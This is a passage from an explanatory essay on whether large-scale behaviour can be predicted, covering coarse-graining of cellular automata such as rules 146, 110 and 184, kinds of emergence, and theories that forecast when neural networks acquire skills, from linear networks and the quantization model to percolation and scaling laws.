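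Because the equation holds for every row, it also holds for the row that results from the first T steps, and for the one after that. One coarse step therefore guarantees all the later ones:

P · f_A^(T·t) · a(0) = f_B^t · P · a(0)

Checking every possible row requires only a limited number of cases, because influence travels only one cell per step. If T equals N, a block's state after N steps depends only on that block and its two neighbours. These contain 3N cells, so blocks of three give 2^9 = 512 cases.

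A summary fails the test if two detailed states have the same summary now but different summaries later, because no rule f_B can then predict both outcomes. A benchmark score can fail this way. If two networks both score 0% on addition today, and the same further training takes one to 80% and leaves the other at 0%, no law can predict future scores from present scores alone.

### From rule 146 to rule 128

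Rule 146 belongs to Wolfram's class three, whose patterns look random. It makes a cell black if the cell and its two neighbours were 111, 100 or 001 (1 is black and 0 is white), and white otherwise. Rule 128 is much simpler, since it makes a cell black only if all three were black. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that rule 146 turns into rule 128 if we group the cells in threes, count a group as black only if all three cells are black, and look at every third step.

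A reader can check this by hand for three neighbouring black blocks, which contain nine black cells. After one step the inner seven cells are still black, after two steps the inner five, and after three steps the three cells of the middle block, so three black blocks produce a black block.

It remains to show that the middle block is black after three steps only if all three blocks were black at the start. Suppose three neighbouring cells are black. Each came from 111, 100 or 001, and the triples that produced neighbouring cells overlap by two cells. After 111, the next triple must begin with 11, so it is 111 again. After 100, it must begin with 00, so it is 001. After 001, it must begin with 01, and no triple beginning with 01 produces a black cell. Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five. By the same argument, those five came from seven, and those seven from nine, which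 make up all three blocks. The middle block is therefore black after three steps if and only if all three blocks were black at the start, which is rule 128.

The same kind of summary fails for blocks of two. In two steps, the cells 100001 become 1001 and then 11, while 000000 becomes 00. Both rows start as three white blocks, but the first becomes a black block and the second a white one.

The coarse version takes less computation, because one update of a coarse cell replaces nine updates of detailed cells. We can also predict its later states without simulating each step, which does not appear to be possible for rule 146. Under rule 128, a coarse cell is black after t coarse steps only if the 2t + 1 coarse cells centred on it were all black at the start, so we can find its colour by checking those starting cells.

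We can forecast the shrinking of solid black regions in this way, but little else. In a random starting row, one block in eight is all black. The chance that a given block is black after t coarse steps is therefore 8^−(2t+1), which is 1 in 512 after one coarse step and 1 in 32,768 after two. Soon nearly every coarse cell is white. Because "white" can mean any of seven of the eight possible blocks, the coarse description leaves out all of the irregular behaviour that made rule 146 look unpredictable. It is useful only for rows that start with large black regions.

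### How often a summary exists

Israeli and Goldenfeld found valid summaries for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped versions. Rule 154 is in class two, so a rule can be hard to coarse-grain even if its behaviour looks simple. It is unknown whether the 16 have no valid summary or only need larger blocks, though Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that more computing power would reveal summaries for them.

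Their method tests candidates rather than constructing them. For blocks of N cells, there are 2^(2^N) − 2 ways to sort the block states into black and white, leaving out the two that give every block the same colour. This gives 254 candidates for blocks of three, 65,534 for blocks of four and over four billion for blocks of five. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) describes a faster search that covered blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop. The search found no summary for 20 rules, including the same 16. Many of the rules that needed larger blocks reduced only to rule 0, which turns every cell white, or rule 255, which turns every cell black.

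The high success rate still needs explaining, because a valid summary has to satisfy far more constraints than it has free choices. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for an explanation in the update table for whole blocks. For blocks of four cells, this table takes 16,384 bits to write out, but a short program can generate it from the original 8-bit rule. The table is therefore full of regularities, which make it more likely that some states can be merged without harm. About a third of the 256 rules had a valid two-colour summary with blocks of two cells, compared with about one in 16 million random automata with the same number of block states.

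They conjecture that almost every automaton has a valid summary at a large enough scale. Their evidence is numerical, and some of it includes trivial summaries such as rule 0. But the trend persisted when they allowed only summaries that divided the states equally between the two colours.

### Relevant and irrelevant detail

A summary can discard two sorts of detail. The first is differences between block states that die out. If swapping one state for another changes nothing after a few steps, the difference is irrelevant, and a forecaster can merge the two states without losing any long-term behaviour. The second is differences whose effects spread through the row indefinitely. These are relevant to the detailed system, but a summary can still merge the states if those effects never show up in it.

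Rule 146 can be coarse-grained by merging block states whose differences are irrelevant, or by also merging states whose differences are relevant. Merging only irrelevant differences, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced the 64 states of a six-cell block to 62, and the 2,048 states of an eleven-cell block to 1,396, a cut of about 32%. The resulting automata have one colour for each remaining state, and their long-term behaviour is as complex as that of rule 146. Coarse-graining rule 146 to rule 128 discards relevant detail as well. Replacing one block that maps to a white coarse cell with another such block can cause changes in the detailed row that spread without limit in space and time, while the coarse row stays exactly the same.

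They illustrate the difference with a system that ends up in one of two repeating cycles. In the long run, all that matters about its starting state is which cycle it leads to. If the two cycles are replaced by two regions of chaotic motion, small differences in the starting state continue to affect the motion within a region, but they can be left out of a summary that records only which region the system is in.

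Removing irrelevant detail is safe but often leaves the problem as hard as before. The large gains in predictability come from removing relevant detail, so they are useful only when nobody needs that detail. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's results, the coarse-grained rule never looked more complex than the original.

### Rule 110 and the choice of question

Rule 110 is the hardest test because it is Turing-complete, so no single method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. Yet it has a valid coarse-graining that follows a fully predictable law. Rule 110 can never produce the five-cell sequence 01010. Such a sequence is called a Garden of Eden because it can occur only at the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld counted each block of five cells as black if it contained this sequence and white otherwise. After one coarse step, every block is white and stays white, so the coarse-grained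 system follows rule 0.

The forecast lets us know for certain, without simulation, that one pattern will not appear, but we learn nothing from it about the moving patterns that carry out rule 110's computations, which are the main reason people study it. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such predictable aspects trivial.

Some readers have overstated this result. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, write that with the right coarse-graining rule 110 "becomes relatively simple and predictable", and compare it with the gas law. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. The comparison with a gas is misleading because pressure, unlike the absence of 01010, is something engineers already wanted to predict. Nobody has found even a trivial summary for rule 30.

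Israeli and Goldenfeld found a less trivial case in a 14-colour automaton that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed to simulate all others. The design leaves some entries in the update table unspecified. If those entries leave the cell's colour unchanged, the automaton has a valid four-colour summary that uses blocks of two cells. Nothing in this summary ever changes. It records three kinds of persistent structure and omits everything more complicated. It can therefore be used to predict where those structures will be at any later time, even though other questions about the automaton are undecidable.

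Rule 184, a simple traffic model, has a good summary. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only whether each pair held no cars, one or two. This summary passes the test exactly. Empty pairs are open road, full pairs are jams, and pairs with one car are mostly flowing traffic, so a forecaster can track a jam without tracking every car.

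An average over a longer stretch of the same road would not be enough. Rows that repeat 01 and rows that repeat 0011 both have cars in half their cells, but every car moves at the next step in the first pattern and only half of them move in the second. *Cellular Automata* (2026) concludes more generally that a successful coarse-graining often has to preserve correlations between cells as well as averages.

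The system determines which summaries have laws of their own, and the forecaster can choose only among those. If none of them includes the quantity they want to predict, the forecaster has to simulate the system or accept an approximation.

### Types of emergence and what each allows

In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Sean Carroll and Achyuth Parola base their classification of emergence on the same test, but they require the two routes to agree only approximately and only for some range of states. The laws of fluids, for example, hold only where there are enough particles. Carroll and Parola also require the way of summarising to stay the same over time, because otherwise it could be adjusted at each moment to fit any law.

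| Type | Relation between the large scale and the parts | Example | What a forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | Many detailed states correspond to one large-scale state, whether or not the detailed system has separate parts | The classical path of a heavy particle, from its quantum wave function | The large-scale law, within its range |
| 1a, direct | Each large-scale unit consists of particular parts, and a short formula gives its state | The Earth's centre of mass | The formula and the law |
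| 1b, incompressible | The same, but a long list of patterns takes the place of the formula | Gliders in the Game of Life | The list, which someone has to discover first |
| 2, nonlocal | Large-scale variables depend on parts scattered across the system | A treaty between states | The state of many or all of the parts |
| 3, augmented | Some large-scale variables are not fixed by the parts at all | Consciousness, on some theories | Observation of the new variables |

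Types 0, 1 and 2 are forms of weak emergence in the traditional sense, which is looser than Bedau's and requires only that large-scale behaviour follow from the parts. Type 3 is close to strong emergence, because a single state of the parts could correspond to several large-scale states, and the detailed law for the parts would give wrong forecasts in some large systems.

1a and 1b differ in how a forecaster finds the right variables. An astronomer can use a formula to calculate the centre of mass of a planet nobody has studied before. There is no such formula for finding gliders, so people have to notice them first, usually by watching the system run. Once they have recognised a glider, they can predict its path as easily as a planet's.

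Type 2 makes it hard to extrapolate from small systems. Carroll and Parola write down a law with an extra interaction between the parts that occurs only when the whole system is in certain arrangements. Experiments on a few parts at a time would never detect this interaction, so forecasts based on them would fail for the large system, even though its behaviour would still follow from its parts under the complete law. Carroll and Parola see no reason to think that electrons behave like this, but they say similar effects are more plausible where the parts are themselves complicated, such as cells or people.

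We can't infer from the type how hard the large-scale law is to solve. The summary that turns rule 146 into rule 128 can be described in one sentence, so it belongs with type 1a, and the resulting law can be solved without simulating every step. Another summary could be just as short but produce a law that has to be simulated.

### When the large scale predicts itself

The examples so far were mostly deterministic. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to systems that involve chance and to summaries whose future depends on their history. The paper compares a good summary to software. When a computer executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b, not on the state of individual electrons in the chip.

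Let X be the detailed process and Z the summary. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, someone who knows the whole detailed history can predict the summary's future no better than someone who knows only the summary's own history.

Causal closure is defined differently, by grouping histories that give the same forecast for the future of Z. One set of groups uses histories of Z, and the other uses the detailed histories of X. If the two sets match, Z is causally closed, because every difference in X that affects Z's future is already visible in Z. Rosas and colleagues prove that causal and informational closure always occur together. However, unless X includes everything that affects the system, the groups are only the best available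 guess about causes.

They also group together histories of X that lead to the same forecast of X's future. These groups and the transitions between them form the smallest machine that can generate X's behaviour, and a machine for Z is built the same way. Z is computationally closed if merging states of X's machine yields Z's machine. The large-scale theory is then a simplified version of the detailed theory and can be derived from it. For any Z that summarises only the present state of X, informational closure guarantees computational closure. The converse does not hold, so knowing X in detail can still improve forecasts of a computationally closed Z.

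A model of a gas in two connected chambers makes this concrete. At each step, chance picks one of n molecules and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, then

- the number falls by one with probability qz/n
- it rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n
- it stays the same with probability 1 − q

These probabilities don't depend on the molecules' identities. With 40 molecules there are about 1.1 trillion detailed arrangements but only 41 possible values of z, and knowing z is enough to make the best possible forecast of its later values. That forecast is still probabilistic. At z = 30 and q = 1, z has a 75% chance of falling and a 25% chance of rising, and knowing which molecules are where would not improve the forecast.

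The requirement is stricter for a deterministic system, because the full detailed state fixes the summary's entire future. A closed summary must therefore determine its own future exactly from its own history. A training run is deterministic if its seed, data and order of arithmetic are fixed, so a trend line that forecasts its loss with even a small error is only approximately closed. That may be good enough in practice, but *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) warns that better numerical predictions do not by themselves establish strict closure.

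A closed summary can also be trivial, as it was under rule 0. Pure noise satisfies the equation because no knowledge helps to predict it. A quantity that can take only one value also satisfies it. Rosas and colleagues can detect these cases because the corresponding machine has only one state. Rule 150, by contrast, has an informative closed summary. Under this rule, a cell turns black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours were black. In a closed ring, each cell counts towards three sums, so the parity of the total number of black cells (whether it is odd or even) never changes. Knowing the parity gives a forecaster one bit of information about the row after a million steps. The parity is also nonlocal, because changing any single cell reverses it.

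One of their examples is a neural network, though a much simpler one than a language model. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between its n neurons, each of which is either on (1) or off (−1), and it tends to recall the stored pattern closest to its present state. Let p_i^μ be the value of neuron i in stored pattern μ, and X_i its present value. The network's overlap with the pattern is

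Z^μ = (1/n) Σᵢ p_i^μ X_i

which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for an unrelated state. With the standard choice of connection weights, w_ij = (1/n) Σ_μ p_i^μ p_j^μ, the total input to neuron j is

h_j = Σ_μ p_j^μ Z^μ

The overlaps therefore determine every neuron's chance of being on at the next step. In a network of 1,000 neurons with five stored patterns, knowing the five overlaps lets us predict recall as well as knowing the state of every neuron would.

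The derivation works because someone chose the weights by a known formula. Nobody chooses a language model's weights that way, and whether trained networks have comparable descriptions is a question for theories of learning. Rosas and colleagues use deep learning as their example of a system where a full description of the parts may not reveal where the large-scale patterns are. Searching through all possible summaries is impractical because there are too many. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways and ten states in 115,975, and a row of just ten binary cells has 1,024 states. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the machines from data is also difficult for large systems.

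### A network that predicts rule 54

Training may itself be a way to find useful summaries. For *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues trained Transformers to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 64 steps of rule 54, a class-four rule with moving patterns that collide. Some networks predicted the final row directly. Others, which the researchers call looped, first wrote out every fourth row along the way, which divided the evolution into 16 stages of four steps each.

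The researchers scored each network by adding the number of bits needed to describe it to the number needed to correct its predictions. Epiplexity is the number of bits needed to describe the network with the lowest total within a given computing budget. It measures how much structure a learner must absorb to predict the data. Rule 54 takes only eight bits to state, so a learner that had enough computing power to apply it 64 times would need to absorb very little.

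The direct networks did better with small budgets. As the budget grew, their predictions improved, and at first their epiplexity rose. Past a certain budget, the looped networks suddenly did better, and both the total and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Writing out intermediate rows helped only when the stages were small enough, and networks that used 2, 4 or 8 stages had no advantage over the direct ones.

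The researchers think the looped networks had probably learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly, while the direct networks lacked the computation to do this and had to learn a growing collection of moving patterns instead. This explanation fits the measurements well, but the researchers inferred it from description lengths and the course of training. They did not identify gliders, or anything else, inside the networks' weights.

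If the explanation is right, a learner with little computing power may need more knowledge than one with a lot. A learner with unlimited computing power needs only the few lines of rules that define the Game of Life, while a limited one has to know about blocks, gliders and guns. The exact search for summaries, which used blocks of up to seven cells, found only trivial ones for rule 54. A network can also use patterns that the search excluded, including ones that are wider than seven cells, that move, or that give only approximate predictions.

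Finzi and colleagues found a limit to such learning in the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection whose solutions are chaotic. Small errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 over a period called the Lyapunov time. The researchers gave a language model the starting state to 10 bits of precision and asked for the state after 30 Lyapunov times. That precision is enough to predict the state for only about seven. The model did almost no better than one given no starting state. It still learned the butterfly-shaped region in which the system spends its time, and roughly how often the system visits each part of it.

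## Theories that derive learning thresholds from the data and the network

Calculating when a network will acquire an ability requires a few variables inside the network that follow their own laws. Krakauer and colleagues call an ability emergent only if such variables exist, and they give a reason to doubt that a language model must contain any.

The large-scale order of a gas comes from simple interactions among vast numbers of interchangeable molecules. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Organisms, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take their structure from a complicated environment and adjust each part individually. Averaging over interchangeable molecules loses little, but training gives every weight its own value, so averaging over weights may lose the information that matters. In the extreme case, the network's internals match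 the training data in every detail, and no simpler description of them exists. The Othello network may be nearer to this extreme than its discoverers thought, since a later study described its representation of the board as a large "bag of heuristics".

Some knowledge-in systems have simple large-scale laws. Evolution shaped every bird in a flock, yet three rules (keep apart, fly the same way, stay close) are enough to explain how the flock moves around an obstacle. For language models, Krakauer and colleagues are persuaded by one study in which the loss dropped sharply just as the network formed an internal representation of syntax. But they know of no theory that predicts which tasks a network can master simply by growing and which require it to reorganise. Such theories exist for some much simpler networks.

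### A network with an exact solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer between its input and output. The network is linear, which means each neuron just adds up its weighted inputs. A single layer of weights could compute anything this network computes, but the second layer of weights changes how the network learns.

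In the main example, the network learns the features of 32 items, which sit at the ends of a branching tree. Close neighbours on the tree share most of their 1,000 features, much as two birds share more features than a bird and a fish. The singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits the correlations between items and features into independent patterns called modes. One mode might separate the two main branches of the tree, and another might separate two twigs. Each mode has a strength s, which anyone can calculate from the data before training starts.

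Let a be the strength with which the first layer of weights carries a mode, and b the strength with which the second layer carries it. The network's output then contains the mode with strength ab, and training changes the two layers as follows:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t counts passes through the training data and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth stops when ab reaches s. Until then, each layer grows in proportion to the other, so two weak layers hold each other back and two strong ones speed each other up. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab obeys

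τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the equation for a population that multiplies until it fills its habitat. Solving it gives the time at which the mode reaches half its final strength, starting from a small value u₀:

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches half its final strength at about 1.3τ, and a mode of strength 1 does so at about 3.5τ. At 2τ, the weaker mode has reached only 5% of its final strength, so someone who judged the network by its answers might conclude that it was not learning that pattern.

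The equation also explains why the change looks abrupt. A mode takes 2.2τ/s to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength, whatever the value of u₀, but smaller starting weights delay the rise. If u₀ is one millionth, the mode of strength 1 reaches the halfway point at 6.9τ instead of 3.5τ, and its rise still takes 2.2τ. A network with only one layer of weights would have no such delay. Its equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode would pass the halfway point at about 0.7τ, regardless of its strength.

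Network size also matters. Saxe and colleagues show that a network with N hidden neurons eventually learns only the N strongest modes. The tenth-strongest mode is therefore absent from every network with nine or fewer hidden neurons and present in every fully trained network with ten or more. This makes it emergent under Wei and colleagues' 2022 definition, even though a forecaster could say before training any network how many hidden neurons the mode requires. It is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because a formula can predict it without simulation.

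In the example, the second layer alone has 32,000 weights, but at most 32 mode strengths describe the course of learning. One can predict later strengths from current ones, so the strengths pass the test that Israeli and Goldenfeld set for a summary. The prediction is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated, the learning rate is small, and the starting weights are already lined up with the modes. Saxe and colleagues therefore also trained networks from small random weights, where the modes compete and learning takes somewhat longer. The formula was still a good approximation, even for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that the nonlinear result probably depended on the task.

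### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Nobody has a list of modes for the English language. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, ask what would follow if something like it existed. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given piece or lacks it. A piece might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. Some pieces are useful more often than others, so networks acquire them in roughly the same order. Finally, they suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the share of predictions that need skill number k is

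p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a constant and ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose the loss on a prediction is L₀ while the network lacks the skill it needs and L₁ once it has it. A network with the first n skills still pays the higher price on every prediction that needs a later one. Adding up those predictions gives

L(n) ≈ L₁ + c · n^(−α)

where c is a constant. This is a smooth power law, even though the network acquires every skill in a single jump. With α = 0.4, for instance, about one prediction in 50,000 needs skill number 1,000. The network can go from useless to perfect at that skill and hardly change its average loss.

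The same assumptions give an onset for each skill. If a network must see m examples of a skill to acquire it, it needs a training set of about

D = m / p_k

examples in all. With α = 0.4, the hundredth skill takes 25 times as much data as the tenth. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the hundredth needs a network ten times as large as the tenth does.

Michaud and colleagues built a set of artificial tasks to check this. Each input specified one of 500 tasks and included a string of 100 binary digits. To solve a task, the network had to learn from examples which three digits mattered and work out whether their sum was odd or even. Some tasks came up far more often than others, following the power law with α = 0.4. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly, as the theory requires. The order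 matched frequency less reliably when network size was the limit, perhaps because the random starting weights favoured some tasks.

The evidence from real language is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of public language models, whose loss fell with model size as a power law with exponent 0.083 (leaving out the largest model, which did not fit). If the theory is right, α should also be 0.083, and a log-log graph of skill frequency against rank should have a slope of −1.083. To find the skills, they took 10,000 words that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped words for which training would adjust the weights in a similar way. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes gave a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

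They describe this as roughly compatible with the theory, but a wide range of other values would be compatible too, because the uncertainty covers values of α from about 0.04 to 0.44. A tenfold increase in parameters removes 9% of the reducible loss at the lower end of that range and 64% at the upper end.

Michaud and colleagues also found that the loss on most individual words improved at several model sizes rather than just one. They suggest that these words depend on several skills, much as a person's height depends on many genes. They acknowledge that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

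The shape of a loss curve is not enough to infer the frequencies of skills, because a smooth power law in the loss can arise without a power law in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained Transformers to predict random walks, in which a marker hops from point to point along the links of a network. The loss followed scaling laws even where the correlations in the data had no power-law structure.

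*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts well how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training time. The paper offers a "domino" model instead, in which finishing one skill sets off learning of the next. The number of skills then grows in proportion to training time, so loss falls equally fast with time and with size, which seems closer to published results. The paper does not present the domino model as a full description either. A forecaster using the quantization model with α = 0.4 would expect the hundredth skill to arrive 25 times as late as the tenth, compared with ten times as late under the domino model.

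### Forecasting later skills from the first

The theory of linear networks gives an exact law for how each pattern grows, and the quantization model gives a list of skills with known frequencies. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) combines the two to forecast the behaviour of a nonlinear network.

Their mathematical model has every skill built in from the start, and training only increases each skill's strength. That strength is a product of two numbers, as in the linear network, so it stays low for a while and then rises quickly. Its growth rate is proportional to the skill's frequency. *Position* (2025), which urges theorists to solve models of this kind first, gives two conditions for learning skill k with unlimited training time. The training data must contain at least one example of the skill, and the model must have room for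 at least k skills.

A real network has to discover the skills, which takes longer. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by training a network on one skill alone and measuring how much slower it was than the model. The network needed about 800 examples and about four hidden neurons to learn that skill. With these constants fixed, they forecast what would happen when the network had to learn five skills of different frequencies. Each task was again to determine whether three hidden digits add up to an odd or even number, and α was 0.6. Their formulas give the following thresholds.

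| Skill | Share of examples | Time to learn, relative to skill 1 | Training examples needed | Hidden neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 3.0 | 4,100 | 8 |
| 3 | 10% | 5.8 | 7,800 | 12 |
| 4 | 6% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

The measured curves for skills 2 to 5 rose close to where the formulas predicted. The predicted relative timing also held for a Transformer trained on the same sort of task with α = 0.9, where the time each skill took to appear grew as k^1.9.

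This is a forecast of several abrupt gains, made from one small experiment without a trend line. The network began to learn each skill at about the predicted time but took longer than predicted to finish, because it spread the skill over several neurons that learned at different speeds. When examples of a skill were scarce, the network learned even less of it than the formula predicted, and Nam and colleagues suspect that it treated the few examples as noise in the common tasks. The forecasts for network size were the least reliable. In some runs the network used its neurons for a rarer skill first, probably because of its starting weights, so a forecaster who did not know the random seed could predict only the usual order of the skills.

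The success also depends on how the researchers designed the tasks. No two skills apply to the same input, so learning one neither helps nor hinders another. The model cannot represent complex interactions between skills, and most of the abilities people want to forecast in a language model probably involve such interactions.

### When scattered facts join up

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied a case where learning one fact helps with others. They reserve the word "emergence" for a gain in performance that is sudden, affects several tasks at once, and happens because the network has learned some general structure in its data.

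They invented a small language to test the idea. A grammar specifies the order of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other parts of speech, and a second set of rules specifies which words may go together. For example, a man can be tall and can walk, but a telephone cannot walk. The language has 900 entities (such as "man") and 18,000 properties (such as "tall"), divided equally among ten classes. Within a class every property suits every entity, but the training sentences use only about 15% of the possible pairs. The network, a small Transformer, was trained mostly to produce sentences freely, but also to put scrambled sentences in order and to build sentences around given words.

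The network learned in three stages. It had learned the grammar after about 100 updates. At around 1,000 updates it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and shortly afterwards it improved at unscrambling and at building sentences. For a long time it matched descriptions to entities little better than chance (10% with ten classes). By about 10,000 updates its score had risen slowly to about 15%, which it could get by remembering pairs it had seen. The score then rose faster, reaching 30 to 35%. Memory alone could have given 20% at best, so the network must have been working out pairs it had never seen.

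Lubana and colleagues explain the late improvement with a graph. It has a point for each entity and each property, and a link between any entity and property that appear together in a training sentence. For example, if the network has been trained on sentences in which a man walks, a man is stoic, and a lawyer walks, a path runs from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", and the network can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. No path leads from "lawyer" to "rings", which is a property of telephones. Such inferences become common once there are enough links to join most of a class into one large cluster, as in Rizi's random network.

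The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties, and p the chance that any given pair has a link. An entity has about pK properties, and each of those leads to about pE entities. Two steps along the graph therefore multiply the number of points reached by p²EK. A large cluster forms if this is more than 1. The threshold is therefore

p_c = 1/√(EK)

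which corresponds to about √(EK) links in total. If new links arrive at a steady rate during training, the number of updates needed should grow as the square root of K. Four times as many properties should double the wait.

The researchers trained networks on languages with different numbers of descriptive properties, K, and compared the learning curves. Changing K did not shift the onset of the grammar or of the rules for verbs, as expected, since neither involves descriptions. The onset of correct descriptions scaled with √K, as forecast. When the researchers divided the number of updates by √K, the points at which the curves for descriptions turned upwards lined up.

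The unscrambling of descriptive sentences also had a clear onset, but the training needed to reach it grew as K^1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. Doubling the number of entities to 1,800 raised the exponent to nearly 2. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this, but they suspect that the network must also learn a procedure for unscrambling, and that the complexity of the language affects how long this takes. Predicting when a network will acquire knowledge is evidently not enough to predict when it will be able to use it.

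The formula gives the rule for how the onset of correct descriptions moves when the language changes, but not when that onset occurs in a given language. In the original language, each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so the threshold comes at about 400 links, or 0.25% of the possible pairs. By the time the network's score turned upwards, memory alone could account for a score of 15%, so the network had already seen a far larger share of the pairs. To predict the onset in a new language, a forecaster would need to observe it in at least one other language, then extrapolate with an exponent that comes from the theory instead of a fitted curve.

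### A threshold for reading further back

All these experiments used data that the researchers had designed. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used ordinary English from a collection of simple stories and from Wikipedia articles. They studied how much of the preceding text a network can use to improve its prediction of the next word, rather than trying to list skills.

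The answer depends on the amount of training text. Words that stand close together have strongly correlated frequencies, and the correlation weakens with distance n, roughly as n^(−β). In a training set of P words, chance alone produces apparent correlations of a size proportional to 1/√P. A network can learn from words n places back only if the real correlation stands out from this noise, and solving for n gives the greatest useful distance:

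n*(P) ∝ P^(1/(2β))

A network therefore starts to use context from distance n only after training on an amount of text proportional to n^(2β). If β were 1, it would need four times as much text to use context from twice as far back.

Uncertainty about the next word falls towards its floor as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding words read. Given the exponent β as well, the loss above its floor should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)). Cagnetta and colleagues trained two kinds of Transformer from scratch on each collection, and the measured slopes agreed closely with this formula. The curves for different distances also lined up on a single curve when the researchers rescaled them using the two exponents.

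Two numbers that describe the text, β and γ, are enough to predict how average performance improves, whatever happens to individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues doubted that such a simple description could work for a knowledge-in system. β comes from counting pairs of words, but there are far too many possible passages to measure γ by counting. The researchers instead estimated γ (0.325 for the stories and about 0.27 for Wikipedia) from the losses of trained networks. In practice, then, a forecaster has to train a good network on the text before using the formula.

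The formula also assumes that a network quickly learns whatever it can from the words within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. The formula forecasts loss in conditions where only the amount of training text limits the network. It gives the amount of text at which words 50 places back begin to help, but it does not predict whether the network will then be able to follow an argument or keep track of who is speaking.

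### The case for a general theory

Simon, Kunin and colleagues, including Michaud, see work of this kind as the beginning of a science they call learning mechanics (*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, 2026). They point out that the architecture, data, goal and update rule used in training are all explicit, and that an experimenter can record every weight at every step. But these simple ingredients interact in complicated ways. Simon and colleagues think it "all but hopeless" to follow individual weights in a large system, so they look for laws about aggregates, as physicists do for gases.

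They offer five kinds of evidence that such laws exist. Some simplified networks have exact solutions, like the one for the linear network. Other networks become simple when theorists imagine them infinitely wide or deep. A few measured quantities, such as loss, follow simple laws. Theorists can work out how to adjust training settings when a network grows, so developers can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. Networks with different designs often form similar internal representations.

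One of their examples forecasts a network's sharpness from little more than its learning rate. Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. When a typical network trains on its whole dataset at every step with learning rate η, its sharpness rises until it is close to 2/η and then stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01, it settles near 200. It stops rising because beyond that point the updates overshoot by more and more, which pushes the weights back towards flatter regions. Theorists cannot yet explain in general why sharpness rises in the first place.

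Sharpness is far from anything a user would notice, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its abilities, personality and goals to psychology, which they place furthest from their own work. They accept that a first-principles account of large language models will be "a heavy lift" and will take considerable time. They write that no existing framework can robustly predict scaling-law exponents across realistic settings, although they count the work of Cagnetta and colleagues as progress. There is also no adequate theory of what natural data are like, and no general solvable model of networks that are nonlinear both in how they learn and in what they compute.

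They expect theorists to solve a list of ten such problems in the next decade, mostly because regularities keep turning up and experiments on networks cost less than experiments in most sciences. This is a good reason to expect more laws about aggregates, but a weaker reason to expect a law for when a particular ability appears, because aggregates can leave out details such as a single ability.

### What is missing for frontier models

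Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a future ability if they could estimate how often that ability would help predict the training text. Three-digit addition illustrates how demanding that estimate would be.

Someone would first have to decide which skills make up addition, which might include recognising that a passage calls for a sum, lining up the digits, and carrying. In the artificial tasks, the researchers wrote the list themselves. For language, the best attempt so far grouped words using the smallest Pythia model, and relied on the assumption that each word depends on a single skill. Michaud and colleagues think this assumption is probably unrealistic, and they describe the method as hard to apply to larger models.

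The next unknown is the frequency of each skill, meaning how many predictions in the training text the skill improves. This is hard to measure before some network has the skill. Counting the sums printed in the text would not be enough, because addition also helps a network predict the total at the foot of an invoice or the new score in a football report. OpenAI's search of GPT-3's data looked for the test problems themselves, so it did not count these other uses of addition.

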